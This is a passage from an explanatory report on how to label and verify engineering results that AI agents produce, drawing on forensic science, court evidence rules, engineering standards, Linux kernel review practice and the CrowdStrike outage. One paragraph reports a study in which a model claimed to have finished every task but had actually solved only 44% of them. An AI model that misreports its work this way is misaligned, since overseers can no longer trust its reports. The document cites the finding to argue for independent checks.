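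The "inconclusive" row shows that this verdict was 2.8 times as common in the study when the prints came from the same finger as when they came from different fingers. It therefore slightly favoured a common source, although people usually treat it as no evidence. An "undecided" mark on an engineering result could also carry information, for example if a checker returns it more often for badly built models.

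Many laboratories translate the ratio into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives an example scale in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). The last two columns give the updated probability of the claim, calculated with Bayes' rule from two different initial probabilities.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI wording | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1 in 1,000 |
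|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Weak support | 67–91% | 0.2–1% |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | 91–99% | 1–9% |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | 99–99.9% | 9–50% |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | 99.9–99.99% | 50–91% |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong support | Above 99.99% | 91–99.9% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Above 99.9999% | Above 99.9% |

Under the guideline, the scientist chooses a ratio and then looks up the matching phrase. The scientist also names both explanations, because the strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. For example, agreement between two solvers can strongly support a claim against the alternative of a solver bug but hardly at all against that of a misread load.

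On this scale, the average fingerprint identification in the 2011 study gives "moderately strong support", which sounds much more modest than "match". The check that raised the bracket result from 80% to 95% gives only "weak support". Both phrases describe the ratios accurately, but a manager who reads "weak support" on a result that is 95% likely to be right will probably draw the wrong conclusion.

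### When weak support reads as innocence

In *The Expression and Interpretation of Uncertain Forensic Science Evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) tested how people interpret such phrases. In their first experiment, 494 students and online recruits read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert's finding pointed towards guilt. The researchers varied the strength of the finding and stated that strength either in words or as a number.

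Readers changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule would require. Those who read that the evidence gave weak support for guilt tended to become less sure that the defendant was guilty, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. The effect was clearest when the expert described the strength of the evidence in words. A second experiment, with 411 people, added evidence that favoured the defendant, and weak evidence of this kind did not make readers more sure of guilt.

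In a follow-up, *On the interpretation of likelihood ratios in forensic science evidence* (2014), Martire and colleagues gave 404 people a similar case and compared four formats: a number, a phrase, a table of the full verbal scale, and a visual scale. Readers given the number came closest to the strength the expert intended and were least prone to the effect.

It may be reasonable for a reader to count weak evidence against the side presenting it. People expect a prosecutor to present the best evidence available, so weak evidence may mean there is nothing better. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested this explanation in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*. In their game, a contestant shows a judge one stick from a set to persuade the judge that the sticks are long, or short, on average. Showing a stick only slightly longer than average to argue that the set was long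 could backfire, but mainly among people who expected contestants to show their most extreme stick.

If that account is right, the effect of an engineering label should depend on who chose the evidence. When an agent picks one check to report and the label reads "limited support", a reader can reasonably suspect that the other checks went badly. A weak result gives no reason for that suspicion if the office runs the same three checks on every bracket and reports all of them. Nobody seems to have tested this with engineers.

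Professionals also misread forensic conclusions. Van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues (2020), in *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, gave fingerprint reports with different styles of conclusion to 269 detectives, lawyers, judges and other professionals. The participants answered about a quarter of the comprehension questions wrongly and overestimated how well they had understood. A 2025 review, *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, concluded that existing experiments do not settle which format people understand best. The case for numbers over words is therefore reasonable but not strong. Engineers can often avoid the choice by naming the check and its result.

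### How four experts confirmed the wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose database search produced 20 candidates. An FBI examiner named Green identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner, Massey, verified the identification, and a unit chief, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed.

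The Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed outside expert then agreed with the FBI. The Spanish police meanwhile matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. According to a follow-up by the Office of the Inspector General, the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the FBI examined Daoud's prints, withdrew its identification and apologised to Mayfield, who had spent 14 days in custody.

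The four experts' errors were closely related. The two prints were unusually alike, so each expert was liable to make the same mistake, much as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made errors in the same geometry. Every expert after the first also knew what the first had decided. If their errors had been unrelated and each expert had a 1 in 600 chance of a false match, the chance that all four would make one on the same print would have been less than one in a hundred billion.

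DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) found circular reasoning in the first comparison. After seeing about ten points of similarity, the examiner began to see other features of Mayfield's clean print in the blurry one, where they did not exist. The review also reports that an international panel convened by the FBI judged the later examinations by Massey and Wieners "tainted" because both examiners knew Green's conclusion. The FBI's label "verified" meant only that a second examiner had looked at the print, not that anyone had reached the conclusion independently.

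In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one kept the original answer. Five people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but the experiment shows that being told someone else's verdict can change an expert's reading of the same print.

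Above all, the panel wanted examiners to document every step of a comparison in more detail, including any discrepancies between the prints and how they explained them. It also recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. But if a laboratory sends only its identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer that conclusion from receiving the file. The FBI Laboratory therefore announced that it would mix in decoy pairs that do not match, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The Inspector General welcomed the reforms but found that some of the laboratory's changes did not fully address the causes of the error.

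Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, describe further changes. Examiners must document their analysis of the latent print before they look at the known one, and must separately record any feature they later rely on that differs from that analysis, which makes circular reasoning visible. Verifiers must complete and document their own examination. The blind verification policy covers single conclusions, presumably because a case with only one such finding has no second print that could expose a mistake.

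The 2011 fingerprint study suggests that blind verification can work very well. Six pairs of prints each led one examiner to a false identification. Each pair in the study went to about 23 examiners on average, so those six had roughly 130 other viewings, and no second examiner made the same mistake. Blind verification might still have failed in the Mayfield case, because that pair was much more deceptive than most.

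An office that wants to use the label "independently verified" accurately could withhold the 180 MPa figure and the first report from the second engineer until that engineer has written down the load and the mounting and calculated a stress. The office could also occasionally include a bracket with a known error. This takes more work than asking someone to "verify 180 MPa", and it only helps prevent the second engineer from adopting the first engineer's conclusion. The second engineer may still put in less effort because they know someone else has checked.

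### Machine evidence without an expert

Courts face a version of the labelling problem when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert witness to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions: it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and it reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The last two correspond closely to PCAST's two tests.

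Rule 702 has a gap because it is about witnesses. Suppose a shelf falls on a customer, and the manufacturer sends a clerk to court with a printout from an AI agent that gives the bracket's peak stress as 180 MPa. An engineer who gave that figure would have to defend the method, but the clerk claims no expertise, and the rule does not clearly apply to the printout. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

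The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, set out the text in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), submitted to the committee's parent body. The proposed rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers "without an expert witness" and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The rule would exempt "the output of simple scientific instruments".

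The committee published the proposed rule in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) lists 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

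Many critics objected to the wording because "machine-generated" could cover emails and faxes, and it was unclear which instruments were "simple". A witness quoted in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected to applying the language used for human experts to "machines, models and algorithms" and wanted standards written for machines. The committee replied that the same AI output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

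The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, praised the rule's aims but argued that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Critics feared that a rule for evidence offered without an expert would lead parties to leave experts out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right, since the rule would have added a requirement where there may now be none.

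The objection that the rule came too early was the hardest to assess. The Department of Justice told the committee that parties were not yet presenting AI evidence without experts, but federal public defenders said they were already seeing it. The defenders distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from one that analyses the contents to infer the owner's key contacts. The committee could not settle the dispute because it had no count of cases in which parties presented AI evidence without an expert.

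### From revision to delay

After the comments, the committee preferred a redraft that covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The redraft spells out Rule 702's four conditions instead of referring to them and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

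The draft note that accompanies the text reads like a specification for a good evidence label. Furman lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data suit the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
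- whether the opposing side has enough information about how it works

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence. The party offering it can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system learned and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. This applies the reasoning behind PCAST's black-box studies to software. It would suit the bracket agent, because an office can compare the agent's stress values with measurements even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

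The note also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate can establish that a printout came from a particular program, but not that the program was right. The same is true of a provenance record on a drawing.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. Its report to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for the 3–4 June meeting listed the rule for information only and recommended no action for now. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to question AI specialists and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting about Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, including whether either is needed. Policy Risk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May* lists that meeting for 15 October in Boston.

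The project's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it. Bellin's summary that the proposal did not survive public comment is accurate for the published text, but the committee kept the redraft under study. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Other jurisdictions are developing their own rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the Canadian province expected to have draft text in November.

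### A gate without a grade

Even if the rule had passed, judges would have used it only to decide whether to admit evidence for the jury to consider. A judge who finds a method 51% likely to be reliable and a judge who finds it 99% likely would both conclude that the party has met this requirement, and neither percentage would be attached to the evidence. These percentages are also estimates of whether the method is reliable, not the probability that a particular output is correct.

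The jury then has to decide how much weight to give the evidence. Cross-examination helps when the witness is a human expert, because a lawyer can ask what the expert assumed about the load. Furman acknowledges that nobody can cross-examine a printout. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning applies equally to a program that errs once in ten cases and one that errs once in ten thousand, so the measured error rate would be more useful to jurors.

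The threshold for admission is also the same for a small contract dispute as for a murder trial. This is acceptable in court because a separate standard of proof applies to the final verdict. An engineering office that copied only the admission rule would have no such second stage. It would mark a bracket "admitted" whether its check had a likelihood ratio of 5 or 420, and the designers of a decorative shelf and an overhead hoist would see the same label.

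## The record of engineering document status and software release gates

Unlike a court's admission rule, engineering approval is tied to a particular use. A drawing may be good enough for checking whether a bracket collides with a pipe but not for cutting steel, so construction firms use a short code to show what a drawing can be used for. Other parts of engineering have rules on who must check a result, how thoroughly, and what happens when nobody is willing to check it.

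### A code for each permitted use

ISO 19650 is the international standard for managing information on building projects. Project teams keep their drawings, models and calculations in a shared store, the common data environment, where every file is in one of four states: work in progress, shared, published or archived. BIMfix's *Ever wondered where those ISO Status Codes* (2025) notes that the better-known status codes come from a British annex to the standard, though clients elsewhere also ask for them. The meanings below follow Autodesk's *Status Codes*, and the last column applies them to the bracket.

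| Code | State | Suitable for | Who could use the bracket drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Work in progress | Nothing outside the team yet | The designer |
| S1 | Shared | Coordination | A pipe designer looking for collisions |
| S2 | Shared | Information | A buyer estimating how much steel to order |
| S3 | Shared | Review and comment | A second engineer |
| S4 | Shared | Stage approval | The client, deciding whether this design stage is finished |
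| A1, A2 … | Published | Authorised and accepted work | The workshop |
| B1, B2 … | Published | Work with partial sign-off and comments | The workshop, where the comments allow it |
| CR | Published | A record of what was built | Maintenance staff |

Drawings with an S code have no contractual force, while those with an A code do. A stress of 180 MPa can therefore appear on both an S1 drawing and an A1 drawing, but only the A1 drawing authorizes manufacturing. BIMfix's *What is the purpose of ISO 19650 suitability codes?* (2025) adds that an S1 design will continue to develop, so the stress value may change.

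The codes record permission and contain very little evidence. A team has to check, review and approve a file before sharing it, but each project team decides what the check covers. One office may recalculate the stress and another may only confirm that the title block is filled in, and both drawings can receive the code A1.

Whiting, in *Status codes*, complains that the industry routinely overcomplicates this simple system. The code is also metadata, so it can get lost when a file moves between systems. UK BIM Framework's *Guidance Part C Facilitating the common data environment workflow and technical solutions* (2021) shows a project with two data environments, where the metadata has to move with the file. If someone emails the bracket drawing to the workshop as a plain PDF, the workshop may never see the S1.

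An office could use these codes unchanged for AI-produced work. An agent's files would start at S0, and a named person would have to move them to A1. The office would still need a separate line to record the checks.

### A second engineer and a seal

ASME NQA-1, the American quality standard for nuclear facilities, is much more specific about the check. It requires a competent person or group other than the original designer to verify a design. The verifier may work for the same organisation. The designer's supervisor may verify the design only in limited cases, such as when the supervisor did not choose the design inputs or dictate the approach, or when nobody else in the organisation is competent to do so.

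The standard accepts three methods of verification. In a design review, the verifier asks, among other things, whether the designer selected the right inputs and made reasonable assumptions. In an alternate calculation, the verifier works out the answer in another way. In a qualification test, someone tests the design under conditions that represent its most demanding use. The review question about inputs is most likely to expose the bracket's misread load.

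NQA-1 also covers software. A team must either verify a program beforehand or verify its results each time. The team must show that the program solves its equations correctly and that the equations suit the physical problem. These two requirements correspond closely to verification and validation as defined here.

Teams normally have to finish verification before they release a design for manufacture. If they cannot, they must identify and control the unverified part, and finish verifying it before anyone relies on the component. This rule is a useful model for an "unverified draft" label because it sets a deadline for removing the label.

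NQA-1 requires less independence than "independently verified" does in this terminology. It allows a design reviewer to read the original calculation first, which can draw the reviewer into the designer's reasoning, as happened to the FBI's verifiers in the Mayfield case. An alternate calculation protects better against this. The standard is also written for human designers and verifiers, so it doesn't specify whether two sessions of the same AI model would count as two parties.

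A professional engineer who seals a document takes personal responsibility for it. In the United States, state laws require a licensed engineer to seal many kinds of engineering documents. By sealing a drawing, the engineer confirms that they prepared it or were in "responsible charge" of the work, which broadly means that they directly controlled and personally supervised it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers applied this idea to AI in its ethics opinion Case 24-02. An engineer used AI-assisted drafting software to produce design documents and sealed them after only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board faulted the engineer for failing to keep responsible charge but did not object to the software as such. The opinion is advice on professional ethics, and state licensing boards make the binding rules.

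Responsible charge is hard to maintain at high volume. An engineer who works 40 hours a week and seals 200 agent-produced bracket designs in that time has at most 12 minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm the load, the mounting and one hand calculation, but not to rebuild each model. Readers can't tell from the seal which of these the engineer did.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed onto a crowded dance floor and killed 114 people. One walkway had hung directly above the other. In the original design, steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, with a nut under each beam to support it.

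Let P be the load that each walkway put on a rod. In the original design, both walkways hung from the same long rods, so the nut under the upper beam had to carry only P. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the beams of the upper one. The nut under the upper beam then had to carry 2P.

The structural engineers' firm stamped the fabricator's drawings to show that it had reviewed them. Nobody had calculated whether the connection could carry the doubled load. The National Bureau of Standards investigated the collapse and found that even the original connection had about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. The change reduced this to about 30%.

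The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. Missouri's licensing board rejected that defence, and the two engineers responsible lost their licences in the state. But the argument explains how the drawings could be stamped as reviewed without anyone doing the calculation, since each party could assume the other had done it.

A more specific stamp might have helped. With "Reviewed; connection strength not calculated", the fabricator would have known that the calculation still had to be done. Checking only the change would have been less useful, because comparing the new connection with the old one would have shown that the load had doubled, but not that the old one was already too weak.

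### How much checking the use deserves

A nuclear plant can afford independent verification of every design, but a shelf manufacturer probably can't. ASME V&V 40, published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, gives a method for deciding how much evidence a simulation needs. The team states the decision it has to make and the model's role in that decision, known as the context of use. It then estimates the model's risk from two things:

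- *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.

People often describe the risk as influence times consequence, though teams usually use a grid with ratings such as low, medium and high. Multiplying the two would be misleading because, on a scale of 1 to 3, a model's minor contribution to a life-and-death decision would score 3, the same as total reliance on a model for a trivial decision.

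Suppose a company is considering two uses for the bracket, both with a load of 800 N. One is to hold a storeroom shelf. The workshop would hang 1,200 N from the first bracket, fixed to the same kind of wall, before making more, so the model has little influence on the decision, and a failure would mostly damage goods. The other is to hold a loudspeaker above a theatre audience, with no load test. The model would then be the only evidence that the bracket can hold the load, and a failure could kill someone.

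V&V 40 divides the evidence into 13 credibility factors and lets the team set a goal for each. Example goals for five of the factors appear below.

| Credibility factor | Storeroom shelf, with a load test | Loudspeaker, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Discretisation error | One finer mesh gives a similar stress | Three meshes give an estimate of the remaining error |
| Use error | The analyst rereads the load and units | A second engineer rebuilds the input from the specification |
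| Model inputs | Thickness from the drawing | Measured thickness, with its tolerance |
| Model form | One reasonable mounting assumption | Several mounting assumptions, using the worst |
| Output comparison | A published test of a similar bracket | Strain measurements on this bracket, on the same kind of wall |

Suppose the mesh study for the loudspeaker leaves an error of up to 3%. The stress could then be as high as 185.4 MPa. Steel that is 3% too thin would raise it to 197 MPa, just under the 200 MPa limit, and steel that is 4% too thin would raise it to 201 MPa. The company therefore has to guarantee the thickness to within about 3%, even if the load and mounting are exactly right. The workshop could not have worked out that tolerance from a general label such as "high credibility".

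The company could also load-test the loudspeaker bracket, which reduces the model's influence and may cost less than improving the model. This is probably the standard's most useful idea for AI-produced work, because an office that doubts an agent's analysis doesn't have to find out whether the agent is reliable if other evidence is available.

The "use error" factor matters most for agents because it covers mistakes in setting up the simulation, such as entering the wrong load. Under V&V 40, each team chooses its own goals, so two careful teams can still disagree about how much checking the loudspeaker needs.

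NASA developed NASA-STD-7009, its standard for models and simulations, after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. During that flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the program's test data. A "validated" label on Crater would have been true for small debris but of no use in assessing the damage from this foam.

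The 2016 revision of the standard scores eight factors from 0 to 4, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data and the history of the model's use. The highest validation score requires the model's results to agree with data from the real system in its real environment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted the V&V 40 approach to AI in a January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs. In its seven steps, the company defines the question, defines the context of use, assesses the risk, plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

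In one of the FDA's examples, an AI system checks the fill volume of each vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium. If a model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up that use. The FDA issued the document as a draft for comment, and even its final guidance does not bind companies.

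### When nobody will check the tool's output

The aviation and car industries have rules for tools that replace human checks. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a tool needs its own evidence only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, specifies that evidence. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, and a tool's level depends on how critical the software is and what the tool does.

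| What the tool does | An AI agent in this role | Most critical software | Least critical software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the product | Writes flight code that nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| Checks work, and its pass justifies skipping a different step | Reviews code, so the team drops some of its tests | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Checks work, and replaces only that check | Reviews code, and every other test continues | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

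The levels differ mostly because a tool that writes code can insert an error, while a tool that checks code can only miss one. The middle row is particularly relevant to labels. If a team sees "tool-checked" and skips a hand calculation that the tool was never meant to replace, it is relying on the tool for more than before. For the most critical software, the tool then needs stronger evidence, even though the tool itself has not changed.

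ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, reaches a similar result in two steps. First, engineers decide whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If so, they estimate how likely the team is to prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence in prevention or detection gives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1), which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2, and anything lower gives TCL3. The team can qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool with evidence such as its record in use, an assessment of how its developer built it, or tests of the tool itself.

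An office can therefore either check every result well enough to catch an AI agent's mistakes, in which case it needs no separate evidence about the agent, or accept results unchecked, which requires strong evidence about the agent. Hamdi and colleagues found that an agent's tests can share its mistakes, so self-checks don't provide high confidence of detecting them.

Qualifying the agent takes a lot of testing. If it analyses n representative brackets with no errors, the office can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 brackets with known answers and no mistakes. Under ISO 26262, a good record in use counts only for the version that was used, so the office would probably have to start again with a new AI model.

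A conventional program is easier to qualify than an agent because engineers can specify what the program should do and inspect its code. An agent accepts almost any request in ordinary language and may give different answers to the same request. The office could limit the agent to analysing flat L-brackets from a standard form, but checking the output will usually be more practical, because a script that compares the load in the input file with the specification is small enough to test thoroughly.

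### Tests and review in software

Software teams usually put a change through several gates. Automatic tests run first, and then another developer reviews the change. A build system turns the source code into a finished program, which the team releases in stages so that it can withdraw a bad version. Each gate catches some problems that the earlier ones missed.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review. In an advisory review, a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection. An effective gate connects the verdict to whatever controls the next step. A gate also needs a real check behind it, which the Hyatt stamp lacked even though the fabricator waited for it before proceeding.

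An agent's own report that it has finished is a poor basis for opening a gate. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Jarmak therefore uses an agent's report to start verification, but never to mark the work complete. Each verification verdict applies to one version of the work, one version of the checker and one test environment. If the work fails, the agent submits a new candidate, which gets its own identity, and the old verdict stays on record.

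The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers, has an unusually clear set of labels for the review gate. Developers send proposed changes, called patches, to a mailing list, and other people's responses become tags on the patch. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* defines these tags.

| Tag | What the named person confirms | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
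| Signed-off-by | They have the right to submit the code, or passed it on | Whether it works |
| Acked-by | They looked at the patch and accept it, perhaps only the part that affects them | How closely they looked |
| Tested-by | They tested it successfully in some environment | Other environments |
| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review, raised any concerns with the author and know of no serious remaining problem | Whether it will work in every situation |

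A reviewer who gives a Reviewed-by tag explicitly offers an opinion without a warranty, which seems more honest than calling the patch "verified". The tag also names the reviewer, and maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to accept, give it more weight when the reviewer knows the subject and has a record of thorough work. An author who substantially changes a patch should remove its Tested-by and Reviewed-by tags and normally mention the removal, a rule that would also suit labels on drawings.

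### The kernel's short-lived AI tag

In 2026, Linux kernel developers also tried labeling patches by origin. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), patches made with AI help were to carry an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally named the agent and the model version. The rule came with Linux 7.0, after developers had agreed at a late-2025 summit that a human must answer for every patch.

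Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag in a July 2026 reply to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Kroah-Hartman wanted to know when someone had used a language model so as to review the patch accordingly, and already found the tag useful. Carpenter (2026) had earlier suggested, in the thread *Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*, that contributors should expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a patch a tool had generated.

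Others thought the tag recorded the wrong information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to replace the model's name with "LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version that listed what the model had done, such as design, code or tests. This would have been more useful to a reviewer, because tests deserve less trust when the same model wrote the code. Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

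By October, about 10% of the 18,533 changes going into Linux 7.3 carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed AI use was actually much higher. Some contributors did not know the rule and others ignored it. If half of all patches involved AI, for example, 44% of the untagged patches would involve it (40 of the 90 in every 100 patches), so a maintainer could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

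Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the written policy, now proposed dropping the tag, and Kroah-Hartman agreed. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reported that key maintainers had made the decision. By early November, the kernel's page on AI assistants no longer had a section on the tag.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI-written code caused a defect. The objection has some force. The post quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but want that information in the cover letter (the message that introduces a set of patches) instead of the permanent change history. This helps current reviewers but leaves less evidence for someone investigating a defect in five years. However, a tag that most AI users leave out would not give the investigator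 reliable evidence either.

The rule that remains, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, focuses on responsibility and checks. An AI agent may not add a Signed-off-by tag. A person must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An agent that finds a non-trivial bug should try to write a program that triggers it. The agent should then write a fix, build it and test it, and explicitly state anything it could not do.

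Maintainers wanted that last statement because they were wasting time on unverified reports and untested fixes. The negative label "not tested" shows readers where to look, and an agent gains little by adding it falsely. In the rest of the procedure, the agent mostly checks its own work. The guidance recommends writing the fix in the same session in which the model found the bug, since its earlier reasoning is still available. This probably produces better fixes, but any error in the model's analysis of the bug will carry over into the fix. A program that reproduces the crash is better evidence than a second analysis by the same agent.

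The kernel project is also adding AI to the review gate. Posch reports that the project now runs several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. If those models all miss the same bug, comparing their results won't reveal it, so the human reviewer's tag is still useful.

### Where a program came from

Reviewers check the source code, but users install the program that a build system makes from it. In 2020, attackers got into the build process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and inserted malicious code into updates that the company then signed and sent to thousands of customers. Reviewers could have read all of the official source code without finding the malicious code.

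SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the protection against this kind of tampering. Barnes borrowed from it for the PROOF Ladder. Its build levels are:

- **Level 1:** the producer supplies provenance that describes how it built the program.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build service creates and signs that provenance.
- **Level 3:** the build service is hardened, so that one build can't interfere with another or get at the signing keys.

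None of these levels depends on whether the program works. If the source code calculates bending stress with the wrong formula, a Level 3 build service will produce a program with the same error. A separate set of levels for source code comes a little closer to checking correctness, because its highest level requires a second person to review changes, though it can't ensure that the review is any good.

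SLSA is still useful for the bracket because it can show that the solver on the agent's computer is the one the office tested. People, and perhaps AI agents, may misread the level as a mark of quality, so the label should say "provenance level 3" and avoid words such as "trusted".

### The update that passed its validator

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update passed its checks.

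Falcon looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with a set of patterns. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern whose definition file listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then never looked for the missing value.

One of the patterns in the July update had a specific condition in field 21. An automatic validator compared the update with the definition file, found 21 fields in both and passed it. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

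The validator compared the update with the definition and correctly reported a match. But whether Falcon could load the update safely was the claim that mattered, and to check it CrowdStrike would have had to run the new pattern in the program itself.

The company's other evidence all had the same gap. The 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in field 21. A stress test passed in March, and four earlier patterns of this type worked on customers' computers, but none of them used the field either. More successes of that kind would have revealed nothing about the fault. Microsoft's certification programme had also tested Falcon, but with the update files available at the time.

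CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* lists the reasons for releasing the update, including the March testing, the earlier successful releases and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The company relied too heavily on a result checked by a tool it had built.

Staged release would have limited the damage. In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of computers, called a canary group, and waits before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 0.1% of the affected computers, it would have crashed about 8,500 of them and could then have stopped. The update was configuration data, not program code, and CrowdStrike had not been releasing this kind of content in stages.

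A canary group works best for faults that appear quickly and often. If a fault affects one computer in 1,000, a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one affected computer, and a group of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. Waiting longer helps catch faults that take time to develop. Aleti and colleagues propose treating all deployed code as provisional, with AI agents monitoring it for as long as it runs.

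Rollback, the last gate, worked only partly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. A team should therefore test whether it can undo a release after the kind of failure it fears most.

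CrowdStrike's fixes address several of these gaps. The build process now compares the number of fields with the number of values, and the program checks the length of the list before reading it. Every field gets a test without a wildcard. New patterns go first to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when to receive them.

A workshop can stage the release of a bracket by making ten, loading them on real walls and waiting a month before making the next thousand. This would reveal a badly misread load or a weak mounting, but probably not a crack that takes five years to grow. Brackets are also harder to recall than files. A structure like a walkway over a hotel lobby can't be released to a small canary group first, so most of the checking has to come before release.

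## Experiments on how labels change human checking

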